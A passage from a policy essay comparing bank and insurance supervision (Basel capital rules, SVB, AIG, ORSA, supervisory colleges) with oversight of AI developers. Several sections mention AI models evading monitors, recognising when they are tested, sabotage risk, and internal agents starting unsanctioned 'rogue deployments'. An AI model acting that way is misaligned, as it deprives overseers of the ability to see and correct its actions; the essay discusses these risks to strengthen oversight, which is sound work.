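In all three cases, the supervisor either had the information it needed or could easily have obtained it. This is strong evidence against relying on supervisors who only collect reports. It is weaker evidence about what determined supervisors could have achieved, because the official reviews concentrated on banks that failed or lost money, and a bank that quietly changed course after a supervisor's warning would not have had a public inquiry.

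### Were the minimum requirements simply too low?

A rival explanation is that the main fault lay in the minimum capital rules, and that better self-assessment would have changed little. The first Basel accord gave ordinary mortgages a risk weight of 50%, so a bank needed €8,000 of capital for a €200,000 mortgage. The second let approved banks calculate the weight with their own models. If a model produced a weight of 15%, the requirement fell to €2,400, or 1.2% of the loan, and a 2% loss would have exceeded it.

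The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* broadly supports this view. The committee concluded that the Basel capital rules had not prevented the crisis and had arguably made it worse by distracting leading experts. It wanted simpler rules that left less to supervisors' discretion. It also wanted a leverage ratio, which sets capital as a share of a bank's assets without adjusting for their risk. With a 3% leverage ratio, the same mortgage would need €6,000 of capital however low a risk the bank's model assigned to it. In *Too important to fail* (2010), the committee again called for action on banks' narrow capital base.

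The eleven firms in the 2008 review entered the crisis with capital generally well above the legal requirements. This doesn't show whether the requirements were to blame, since a bank can comfortably exceed a minimum that is far too low. More capital would have absorbed more of the losses on mortgage securities, and might have made lenders slower to doubt the banks.

However, the account explains Northern Rock less well. The market for its mortgage securities had closed, and a few more percentage points of capital are unlikely to have reopened it. Higher minimums would also not have helped managers see that their exposures were growing or made supervisors act on what they knew.

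The two explanations also overlap. The second accord let a bank's own estimates lower its minimum capital requirement, so the rules were weak partly because self-assessment was weak. Northern Rock, for example, announced a larger dividend after it was approved to use its own estimates. Pillar 2 was supposed to correct minimums that were too low for a particular bank, but in 2007 it was too new and supervisors were too passive. Probably, low minimums explain more of the damage from mortgage losses, and poor assessment explains more of why the losses came as a surprise. A sensible reformer would fix both, and would not let a firm's own estimates reduce its minimum.

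### What could recur in AI risk reports

A bank run has no close equivalent in AI. A bank can fail because its creditors fear that it will, but an AI model does not become more dangerous because investors lose confidence in its developer. AI developers also have no risk weights to lower, but an optimistic assessment could let them release a model earlier, as it could let a bank pay a larger dividend.

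AI developers could make almost the same error about correlations. Suppose Fennick, the invented developer, protects its internal coding model with an automatic filter, a second AI model that monitors the first, and human review. Each misses one harmful action in ten. If Fennick assumes the failures are independent, it will estimate that one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. But if the filter and the monitor were trained on the same examples, the same trick may get past both. If those two always fail together, and human review still fails independently, one action in a hundred gets through, ten times as many as Fennick estimated. Its supervisor should ask for tests of all three safeguards working together, not just a separate result for each.

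Developers could also neglect whatever they cannot measure, as banks did with liquidity. A risk report with precise scores for hacking ability and only a short paragraph on whether the model might deceive its monitors would look more complete than it was. Past experience could mislead developers as it misled banks, because the absence of serious incidents with weaker models is weak evidence that a stronger one is safe. Developers are worse off than banks in one respect, because banks had decades of records on defaults and house prices, while a developer may have used its latest model for only a few weeks.

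Some firms gave themselves credit for improvements they hadn't finished. To avoid this, an AI developer should report only safeguards that are already working, with the date each began and the share of the model's activity it covers. If Fennick plans to extend its monitor to all its coding agents by June, its February report should count only the agents it monitors in February.

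## Does supervisory challenge work

If Fennick's February report counts only the agents its monitor already covers, somebody still has to check the count. Supervisory challenge means questioning and testing a firm's account of itself, with consequences if the account falls short. Supervisors have challenged insurers and banks for long enough to provide some evidence of the effects, and outside reviewers have recently begun doing something similar at AI developers.

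### Five degrees of challenge

A supervisor can receive a self-assessment, read it, question the firm about it, test its claims independently, and impose a consequence if the assessment is poor. Suppose Saltmarsh Mutual estimates that a severe storm would cost it €12 million. A supervisor who only receives the report has the figure on file. A supervisor who reads it may notice that the estimate relies on ten years of weather records, and could then ask why Saltmarsh ignored a worse storm twenty years ago. To test the estimate, the supervisor could run Saltmarsh's list of insured houses through a different storm model. If that model gave €20 million, the supervisor could order Saltmarsh to buy more reinsurance.

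| Rules | Receive | Read | Question | Test independently | Impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's internal-use summaries** | Yes | Not required | No specific power | No | For misleading statements or breaking the company's own framework |
| **US ORSA** | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access to supporting documents | Expected, mostly during examinations | Fines for lateness; other powers if the insurer looks troubled |
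| **ICP 16** | Implied by the duty to review | Required | Left to each country | Guidance recommends the power to order extra calculations | Supervisors must require improvements where necessary |
| **ICAAP in the euro area** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the supervisor's own risk scores | Binding capital add-on |

A US commissioner can fine an insurer for filing its report late without opening it, so a penalty does not always mean that a supervisor has read the report closely. Practice under ICP 16 also varies, because some countries still lack capital rules that reflect each insurer's risks. IAIS's *Thematic note on how to build a risk based solvency RBS regime* (2026) proposes building such rules on the ORSA. Until those countries have them, their supervisors have less to compare an insurer's own figures with.

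### What happened when US insurers had to assess themselves

States adopted the ORSA law in different years and exempted small insurers, so researchers can compare insurers that had to comply with those that did not. *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct?* (Hills, Hribar and Krupa, 2025) makes this comparison for 139 listed insurers between 2007 and 2019, counting penalties for mistreating customers, for example by delaying claims or overcharging. In one such case in 2010, New York fined UnitedHealth $5.05 million and ordered it to refund $114.5 million in premiums.

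The law seems to have made this behaviour more common. An insurer's chance of incurring at least one such penalty in a year rose by 6.5 percentage points compared with insurers not subject to the law. The increase began about two years after a state adopted the law and lasted more than five years. The rise was 10.7 points among insurers with earlier violations, and Hills and colleagues found no effect among those with none.

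They suggest that managers had overestimated the cost of breaking the rules. Suppose Pellworth could save $3 million a year by paying claims slowly, but its managers avoid this because they vaguely fear a scandal. For the ORSA, their staff estimate about $1 million in lost business and a 30% chance of a $2 million fine. The expected cost is $1.6 million, so slow payment now looks profitable. Hills and colleagues obtained a real insurer's 2014 risk report, in which the company rated the likelihood of regulatory trouble as medium and its impact as low.

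Another explanation for the increase is that the reports helped regulators catch more violations. Hills and colleagues tested this by separating the lead state, which receives the ORSA summary, from the other states where an insurer operates. The increase was in the other states, and the change in the lead state was not statistically significant. This is good but not conclusive evidence against that explanation, because a group's other home states can also ask for the summary. Regulators may also have become stricter with large insurers for unrelated reasons.

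The study measures how insurers treated policyholders, not their risk of failure. The increase was concentrated among insurers that had reduced their overall risk, so an insurer could have become financially sounder while treating its policyholders worse. The finding is a reason for caution about small penalties for AI developers, such as the fines in California's law.

Share prices are a second kind of evidence. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return investors would normally expect given the market's movement. Eastman and Xu (2021), in *Market reactions to enterprise risk management adoption*, studied key dates leading up to the NAIC Act. After November 2011, when it was fairly clear that the Act would pass, investors rewarded insurers that already managed their risks across the whole company and penalised those that did not.

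The reaction could mean that investors expected the Act to make insurers safer, or only that they expected the second group to face compliance costs the first had already paid. Eastman and Xu also found that insurers' shares fell when they adopted this kind of risk management before 2005, but rose when they adopted it after 2005, the year the rating agency Standard & Poor's began to consider it in its ratings. Investors seem to have valued the practice partly because Standard & Poor's was assessing it.

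Neither study isolates the effect of challenge, because the laws introduced the assessment and the regulator's review together.

### Closer supervision of banks

Bank researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of supervision by comparing banks that received different amounts of it. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of their supervisors' time, with banks of similar size that rank lower in other districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and did not grow more slowly. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied savings and loans, a type of mortgage lender, in the 1980s. When one regional supervisor moved its office and lost many of its examiners, the lenders it oversaw took more risk.

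Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor who teaches law at Harvard, accepted in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (July 2026) that studies of this kind, taken together, suggest supervision has made banks safer. However, an average improvement does not show that supervisors can spot a bank that obeys every rule and is about to fail. Three of the 25 largest US banks collapsed within weeks of each other in 2023, which Tarullo thinks suggests that supervisors can't.

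### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, the first of the three to fail, had quadrupled in size in a few years by serving technology start-ups. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, against about 45% across the industry, so nearly all its depositors had a reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds that would lose about 6% of their value for each one-percentage-point rise in interest rates. Rates then rose sharply. The rules let a bank of its size leave those losses out of its capital ratio until it sold the bonds. It reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was minus $3 billion.

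The bank's own assessments had contained warnings. In July 2022, its liquidity stress test showed that it had too few assets that it could quickly turn into cash. Its supervisors took no action, and may have accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was only "operational". When its models of liquidity and interest-rate risk gave bad results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its business. It had also dropped its protection against rising rates and had no chief risk officer for most of its final year.

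Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had read its assessments and raised some questions. They concentrated on how the bank managed its liquidity risk and paid too little attention to how much liquidity it had. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

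### Why willing supervisors still miss things

Tarullo thinks such failures would recur even under capable and willing leaders. He starts with why supervision is necessary. Nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure the way an inspector can measure a factory's pollution. Regulators therefore set limits on things they can measure, such as capital, and rely on supervisors to notice when a bank obeys the limits but is still taking too much risk. Outsiders can see that a bank has made property loans but not how carefully it chose them. Poor loans may also perform well for years before a slump exposes them.

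For the same reasons, few people can judge the supervisor. Banks complain to the supervisor's superiors or to Congress when supervision is too strict, but they have no reason to complain when it is too lenient, and the public cannot tell. Few people demand strictness in good times, when most want more lending. In 2006 members of Congress from both parties attacked proposed guidance on commercial property loans. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans.

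Senior officials know this, so they try to direct their staff with a list of priorities, which becomes a checklist. Suppose a supervisor at Eastmoor Bank has ten priorities to examine by June and notices that most of the large depositors work in one industry, which would take two weeks to look into. A supervisor who skips an item to investigate and finds nothing is reprimanded immediately, while one who works through the list has followed instructions even if Eastmoor later fails. Supervisors have told Tarullo much the same when asked about their careers.

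A checklist can also make supervisors too strict about minor points, because criticizing a bank's procedures in writing shows their superiors that they have been busy. The same office can therefore annoy banks with trivial demands and miss the problems that will destroy them. This seems to me the most original part of the argument, but the evidence for it is mostly Tarullo's experience and conversations. We can't tell from the official reports on Silicon Valley Bank whether anyone on the supervisory team raised the right concern and was overruled.

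#### Replies, and Tarullo's remedy

Defenders of supervision can point out that the public sees only its failures, since no one writes a report when a supervisor persuades a bank to sell risky bonds in time. They can also point out that decisions that looked reasonable in 2021 look foolish in hindsight. Tarullo concedes both points. Some defenders would put more of the blame on the rules, as Feldberg, Mott and Cetina do in *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors* (2025). If SVB had been required to deduct its bond losses from its capital, its supervisors would not have needed unusual insight to act.

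This last reply is persuasive for Silicon Valley Bank but does not remove the need for supervisors. Tarullo argues that without them, capital requirements would have to be so high that banks would lend much less or risky lending would move to unregulated firms. He would raise requirements moderately and set deadlines for deciding whether to act on a supervisor's concern. He rejects paying supervisors bonuses linked to the market price of the bank's securities, because that price cannot reflect information investors don't have.

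Tarullo's main hope is that an agency could use its own AI model to read confidential bank data, supervisors' notes and market reports, and flag anything odd. Supervisors would have to investigate each flag and record their conclusion, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. The model has no career to protect, so it would flag unpopular concerns too. Tarullo admits that this is speculative.

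Record-keeping may matter more than the model. A simpler Federal Reserve model had indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank, but nobody followed it up.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Outside reviewers of AI developers have a much shorter record. The nonprofit evaluator METR began by reviewing a 2025 pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

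In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted text and agreed with the overall conclusion, but thought several supporting claims were weak. It disagreed mainly about the tests for misaligned behaviour, which may be less sensitive if a model can tell it is being tested. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about. Anthropic revised the text three weeks later, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised version. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended reading the review of the original, so that readers could still see the first version's faults.

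METR was more critical of another report from the same month, on whether AI could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR found that the evidence in the report did not support the report's conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. It then wrote an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

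In both February reviews, METR was reassured partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but no reviewer could have it before a model's first internal use, when the assessment would be most useful.

#### The August report

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two there, which it thought was probably too high, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

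Anthropic's statement was defensible as arithmetic, but it reassured the public more than the company's own analysis justified. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could detect the difference in tone only because it had both versions. California could not make that comparison, because it receives a summary and cannot demand the full assessment.

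METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

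### Four companies at once

Earlier in 2026 METR tried a different format with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It made its own assessment of the AI agents each company used internally, instead of reviewing the company's own report. The companies shared their best internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which confidential facts METR could publish, but could not veto the public report.

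METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

METR acknowledged that a company could withdraw from the process without the public finding out, at any time before that company approved the confidential information for publication. If Fennick had joined, read an alarming private report and withdrawn, readers would have seen an assessment of the other four and assumed that nobody had asked Fennick. METR also wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced the design and some smaller decisions. It resisted relatively few redactions, avoided inviting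 comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor especially relevant. One would expect such compromises from a reviewer that needs the companies' permission to conduct another review.

### Reviewers inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators should be experts in testing frontier models, own no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it for money or operations. OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay.

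Amodei compared Anthropic's plan to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the comparison to hold. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

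Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and can end it. The criticism of staffing is also fair, since the Federal Reserve's teams at the most important banks were several times the size of METR's for its autumn assessment. The charge about independence is harder to judge. METR published criticisms that one would not expect from a reviewer trying to please, including one of a miscounted survey answer. But it also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about current catastrophic risk each time, and an outsider cannot tell whether that was because Anthropic was right.

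In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra objects to auditing at this stage because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. An auditor therefore has few precise claims to verify. Cotra would make the evidence public so that many researchers could dispute what it means. METR's autumn assessment supports this argument for more readers, because METR wrote that much of the evidence it had to withhold had several plausible interpretations.

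### Publishing without compelling, and compelling without publishing

Suppose a reviewer finds in February that Fennick's monitor misses a third of the harmful actions in a test. An embedded assessor could tell Fennick's managers and, after redactions, the public. Customers and legislators might then pressure the company, but Fennick could keep using the model in the meantime. A supervisor with powers like a bank regulator's could limit the model's access that week, but if it did nothing, the public might never learn of the finding.

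The assessor depends on the company's permission, while the supervisor depends on its agency's leaders, who may be less independent in future. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the job protection of the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, and Tarullo expects the ruling to extend to most bank regulators. A president who wants faster growth could then replace a strict regulator with a lenient one.

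Supervisors and outside assessors would work better together. The hardest problem Tarullo raises is that nobody outside an agency can see when its supervisors are too lenient. An assessor who publishes a serious finding about Fennick gives Congress and the press something to compare with the supervisor's response. The supervisor could require Fennick to give the assessor access, so that Fennick could not quietly withdraw. But this would help only if the assessor could publish the finding itself, redacting only methods and security details.

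#### Capture, pay and expertise

Tarullo doubts that the hope of a job at a bank explains much of supervisors' leniency, although capture is the usual explanation. Banks have good reason to hire the most rigorous supervisors, and Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) concluded that banks hire them mainly for their expertise, particularly when enforcement increases. The 2023 bank failures provide clearer evidence of a shortage of skilled supervisors. The FDIC had trouble staffing its team at Signature Bank and found that the team lacked experience suited to such a fast-changing bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general made a similar criticism of the staff assigned to Silicon Valley Bank while it was growing.

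An AI supervisor would probably have more trouble with both. Few people can judge whether a test of a model's honesty is sound, many of those who can already work for developers or know people who do, and the government cannot match what developers pay. A rule as strict as the one for accountants might exclude many of the few people able to do the work. A more practical rule would bar shareholdings and close personal relationships, require weaker ties to be published, and have two evaluators with different funders examine the most important claims.

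Money matters less directly for METR, which took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn work but accepted free use of the company's models. Losing access to a developer would hurt METR more, because it could no longer do its most valuable work. A law could reduce this dependence on developers by letting an agency, rather than the developer, choose the evaluator and decide when its work ends.

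## Groups of companies and groups of supervisors

Fennick's supervisor could miss a danger that lay partly in another company with the same owner, even after choosing a good evaluator and testing every claim in the report. Insurance supervisors learned this from American International Group (AIG), which had about $1 trillion in assets when the US government rescued it in September 2008.

### One bet in two places

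AIG Financial Products, which was not an insurer, sold credit default swaps, contracts that work much like insurance on bonds. The most damaging ones covered securities backed largely by mortgages. When those securities lost value or AIG's credit rating fell, the banks that had bought the swaps could demand cash as collateral.

AIG's life insurers lent bonds to banks in return for cash, which a sister company invested for them. Most of these loans lasted a month, after which a bank could return the bonds and take its cash back. Yet at the end of 2007, AIG had 65% of the cash in securities that were sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) puts the losses for 2008 at about $21 billion on the securities lending and $28.6 billion on the swaps.

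Late in 2005, AIG Financial Products decided to stop selling swaps on subprime mortgages because it thought lending standards were getting worse. That December, AIG raised the limit on asset-backed securities from 66% to 75% of the cash from its securities lending, according to Peirce (2014), *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*. Two years later, the company's auditor complained of "a lack of cross AIG evaluation of risk exposure to a sector".

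The two businesses also depended on the same credit rating and the same cash. On 15 September 2008 the rating agencies downgraded AIG. Demands for collateral on the swaps reached $32 billion, up from $23.4 billion three days earlier, and AIG paid out $5.2 billion that day to banks returning bonds they had borrowed. Someone assessing either business alone could have assumed that the rest of AIG would provide cash in an emergency.

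### Who supervised what

By Peirce's count, more than 400 regulators oversaw some part of AIG.

| Part of AIG | Supervisor | What limited its view |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent company** | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks | It relied on other supervisors for about 85% of AIG, measured by capital |
| **71 US insurers** | State insurance departments | They examined the parent only as far as it affected the insurers |
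| **Financial Products** | OTS, through the parent | The OTS considered the swaps outside its authority |
| **Banque AIG, a French subsidiary of Financial Products** | European supervisors | They covered only its European business |

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised AIG's parent company because the group owned a savings bank, which held 0.14% of the group's assets. Texas was the lead state for life insurance and three other states led on other lines, but a lead state could only coordinate. New York was the primary regulator of 10 of the 71 insurers, according to testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

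Different supervisors looked at each half of the problem. The OTS told AIG's board in March 2006 that stress testing at Financial Products was weak, and a year later it recommended that the company revisit its models. In early 2007 the lead states for life insurance began examining the securities lending. A former New York official said that AIG had not fully disclosed how the programme worked, according to interview notes by Noonan (2010) for the commission that investigated the crisis. There was no estimate of how much AIG as a whole stood to lose if mortgages went bad.

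### Were the insurers at fault too?

Eric Dinallo, who ran New York's insurance department, blamed Financial Products. He told the Senate that without the crisis there, nobody had reason to expect a run on the securities lending programme, and any losses would have been manageable (Wutkowski (2009), *New York Regulator Says AIG Securities Lending Losses Manageable*). But he conceded that the department had not monitored the programme as well as it should have before late 2007 (PropertyCasualty360 (2009), *Senators Rip State, Federal Regulators Over AIG Mess*).

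The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed the rescue, partly agreed with Dinallo. It thought the swaps would probably have brought AIG down on their own, while the securities lending made a private rescue or an orderly bankruptcy much harder. Peirce objects that the usual account leaves out the regulated insurers, whose mortgage losses were an equally large part of the collapse. McDonald and Paulson's figures support this objection, showing that eight of AIG's eleven largest US life insurers would have ended 2008 with negative capital without money from the rescue.

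Dinallo may well be right about what started the run, but that does not excuse the investments. McDonald and Paulson found that some of AIG's mortgage securities later suffered permanent write-downs, so AIG would still have lost some of its money if it had held them.

The panel concluded that the OTS had the power and the duty to make AIG reduce its risk. Peirce argues that AIG needed better risk management and that another regulator would not have supplied it. A group-wide self-assessment is a compromise between these positions because the company does the analysis and a supervisor checks it.

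### One assessment for the whole group

Under the NAIC Act, a group can conduct one ORSA for all its insurers. The Act's definition of a group includes affiliates that sell no insurance, so an assessment of AIG's group would now have to consider a business like Financial Products.

Suppose Pellworth's parent company also owns a life insurer in Texas and an investment firm in London, and Ohio is the lead state. Ohio receives the group's report every year, and the Texas commissioner can ask for it too. If the parent were Swiss, the group could instead send both states the report it files with FINMA, provided that report contained comparable information.

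A group ORSA might not have saved AIG. *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (Finn, 2010), the testimony of an OTS official, reports that until June 2007 the models at Financial Products showed only a remote chance of loss even in the worst case. Adding up such estimates across the group would have made the total risk look small too. A sum of exposures would have been more useful because it needs no model. At the end of 2007 AIG had about $78 billion of swaps on the worst category of securities, and had invested roughly $50 billion of the lending cash in assets sensitive to the same market. A director who saw those two figures together might at least have asked why one part of the company was buying what another had stopped insuring.

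### The enterprise risk report

State holding company laws require a second document, the enterprise risk report, which regulators call Form F. It covers risks to an insurer from elsewhere in its group. The version in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 18 of the Delaware Code* differs from the ORSA summary in several ways.

| | ORSA Summary Report | Enterprise risk report |
|---|---|---|
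| **Who files** | The insurer | The person or company that ultimately controls the insurer |
| **Main question** | Does the insurer or group manage its risks well and have enough capital for them? | Which risks in the group could harm the insurer? |
| **Who is covered** | Insurers above the premium thresholds | Every insurer that must register as part of a holding company system |
| **Who may see it** | State, federal and foreign financial supervisors, among others | Insurance commissioners in states with similar secrecy laws |

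Putting the duty on the controlling company makes sense because Pellworth's managers may not know what the London investment firm is doing. The limit on sharing is harder to defend. Foreign members of a supervisory college can receive ORSA material, but under Delaware's law the commissioner could not give them the enterprise risk report, which deals most directly with risks that spread between companies.

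Delaware also requires the controlling company to file a calculation of the group's capital and, for insurers that meet certain criteria, a liquidity stress test. The stress test most closely addresses AIG's problem, which was that its insurers owed cash sooner than they could sell their investments. Another rule lets the commissioner block risky transactions. For example, a life insurer with $10 billion in assets must give the commissioner 30 days' notice before lending its parent $300 million.

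### A supervisory college at work

From 2006 the OTS held an annual college for AIG, which foreign supervisors and US state insurance regulators attended. Peirce dates the first meeting to 2005. AIG's managers gave presentations and answered questions, and the supervisors then met without the company to compare their concerns. The OTS also met separately with individual foreign regulators to discuss risks in their countries. It had cooperation agreements with all but two state insurance regulators and with some foreign authorities.

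These arrangements gave the OTS information but little extra power. In January 2007 European authorities recognised it as an equivalent supervisor for the whole group, but Finn points out that this did not change its powers under US law. The OTS could demand information directly from AIG's insurers only for limited purposes, such as assessing a material risk to the savings bank or the parent. Finn's account of the college mentions no joint estimate of AIG's mortgage exposure, although members had begun to examine both sources of that exposure by 2007.

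Insurance colleges still leave most decisions to their members. The group-wide ORSA that ComFrame requires gives them a common document to discuss, but under the NAIC Act a commissioner who shares ORSA material delegates no authority. If Pellworth's college agreed that the London firm was too risky, only a supervisor with power over that firm could order it to change. In the EU, the supervisors of a cross-border bank must go further and try to reach a joint decision on its capital. If they fail, each decides for the part it oversees.

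AIG's supervisory college shows that members can meet every year, exchange documents and still not combine what they know. It is one case, studied because the company collapsed, so it cannot show how often colleges succeed. Most authorities had trouble with the IAIS definition of an insurance group, so even deciding which companies to discuss can be difficult.

### When an AI developer is several companies

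AI developers can also belong to groups of companies. A nonprofit may control the company that trains the models, or the developer may be part of a much larger technology company, as Google DeepMind is.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a developer's affiliates as those that control it, those it controls, and those with the same controller, whether directly or through intermediaries. The law counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large. If a developer called Fennick earned $100 million last year and a sister company earned $450 million selling software, their combined $550 million would put Fennick above the threshold. But only Fennick would have to produce a framework and risk summaries. The sister company would not have to unless it trained a frontier model itself, and neither would a nonprofit parent, even one that can overrule Fennick's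 safety staff.

This creates two possible gaps. Suppose Fennick trains a model with 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations and an Irish affiliate continues the training with another 0.5 × 10²⁶. The finished model is above California's threshold of 10²⁶, but the law defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used", so each company could argue that it had not used enough. A court might reject this argument as a trick. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves less room for it because it defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

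The other gap is that neither state's definitions specify whether "internal use", for which Fennick must summarise its risk assessments, includes use by an affiliate. If the Irish company counts as a third party, giving it the model would normally be a deployment, which requires a public report. But both laws make an exception when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Fennick could therefore argue that its affiliate's research with the model was neither deployment nor internal use, and report nothing about some of the riskiest work in the group. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the state's AI office has rule-making authority, so New York could close this gap by rule.

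An ORSA covers whether capital could move between companies in a group. Similarly, Fennick's report should explain whether its safety staff could shut down a model running in Ireland or would have to ask the managers of the company there. The enterprise risk report is a precedent for making the ultimate parent file as well, which would help because only the parent may know that the sister company has promised customers the new model by April.

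New York's disclosure statement will not reliably identify that parent. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, but a nonprofit might control Fennick through the right to appoint directors while owning less than that. If the ultimate parent is a listed company, the threshold is 50%.

Shared suppliers fall outside all these definitions because they do not share an owner with the developer. Suppose Fennick and two rivals keep their models with the same computing company, and each estimates a 2% chance of a serious break-in there each year. A supervisor who treated these risks as independent would calculate the chance of all three models being exposed in one year as 8 in a million. If one break-in would expose all three, the chance is 1 in 50. A supervisor can discover this only by reading the three reports together and asking where each model is stored.

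### What an AI college could share now

California, New York, the EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute could form a college for Fennick without a new law if they discussed only public documents. The documents Fennick publishes under the two states' laws would be easy to compare, because the laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

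Confidential reports are harder to share. Suppose Fennick tells both states in a summary that an internal model has learned to avoid its monitor. New York's office has discretion to pass the summary to "other governmental entities" and may consider the need to coordinate when deciding. That wording is broad enough to include California and perhaps foreign authorities, though it does not name them as the NAIC Act does. New York exempts what it sends from its own public-records law, but it cannot exempt the recipient's copy from the recipient's law. California's exemption covers summaries made under California's statute, so a summary received from New York might need separate protection.

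California has much less freedom to reply, because its express permission to share reports does not cover internal-use summaries. It may share incident reports with "appropriate state agencies", but it is unclear whether these include agencies of other states, and the list of recipients includes no foreign authority.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with which it has a confidentiality arrangement, so it would need one with each state and with Britain. The British institute tests models with developers' agreement, and what it can pass on depends on the terms it accepted.

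For now, the simplest solution is for Fennick to send the same summary to all four authorities and consent to their discussing it. This depends on Fennick's cooperation, so it might fail when the college most needed the information. A better law would copy the NAIC Act by naming foreign supervisors and college members as permitted recipients, provided they can keep the material secret. It should also let one authority accept a report written for another. Both states can already accept compliance with a suitable federal rule on incident reporting, but they cannot do the same for internal-use summaries.

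The college would also need a leader. New York is the strongest candidate under present law because it can share summaries and make rules, and its AI office is in the department that succeeded the insurance department Dinallo ran. New York could begin by requiring Fennick to list which company trains, uses and stores each of its models. It could do this without waiting for the other three authorities, because the RAISE Act lets the office decide what a disclosure statement must contain.

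## How one text became law in many states: NAIC accreditation

New York can change its own rules for Fennick, but not California's. Insurance commissioners have the same problem, because each state regulates the insurers based there and an NAIC model law has no force until a state legislature enacts it. Yet large US insurers now conduct ORSAs under nearly the same statute everywhere. The NAIC estimates that they file about 300 summary reports a year, 200 for groups and 100 for single companies. States enacted matching laws mainly because of accreditation, the NAIC's certification that a state's insurance department meets common standards.

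### How a model law becomes a standard

The programme began after several large insurers failed in the 1980s. Congress opened an inquiry in May 1988, and commissioners started planning accreditation that September, according to NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026). The commissioners presumably feared that Congress would take over insurance regulation if the states did not improve it.

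Suppose commissioners propose in spring 2027 that a new model law become a standard. They must explain how it relates to insurers' solvency, how many states already have it and, if they can estimate it, what it would cost. They must also say whether each state needs "substantially similar" text and, if so, which parts of the model are essential. After public testimony, NAIC members vote in the autumn on whether to continue. If they continue, everyone has 2028 to study the proposal. In 2029 the NAIC holds another hearing and two votes, each needing a 60% majority, and the standard takes effect on 1 January 2032. A three-quarters vote of the accreditation committee can start a faster process. Changes to NAIC manuals need no waiting period.

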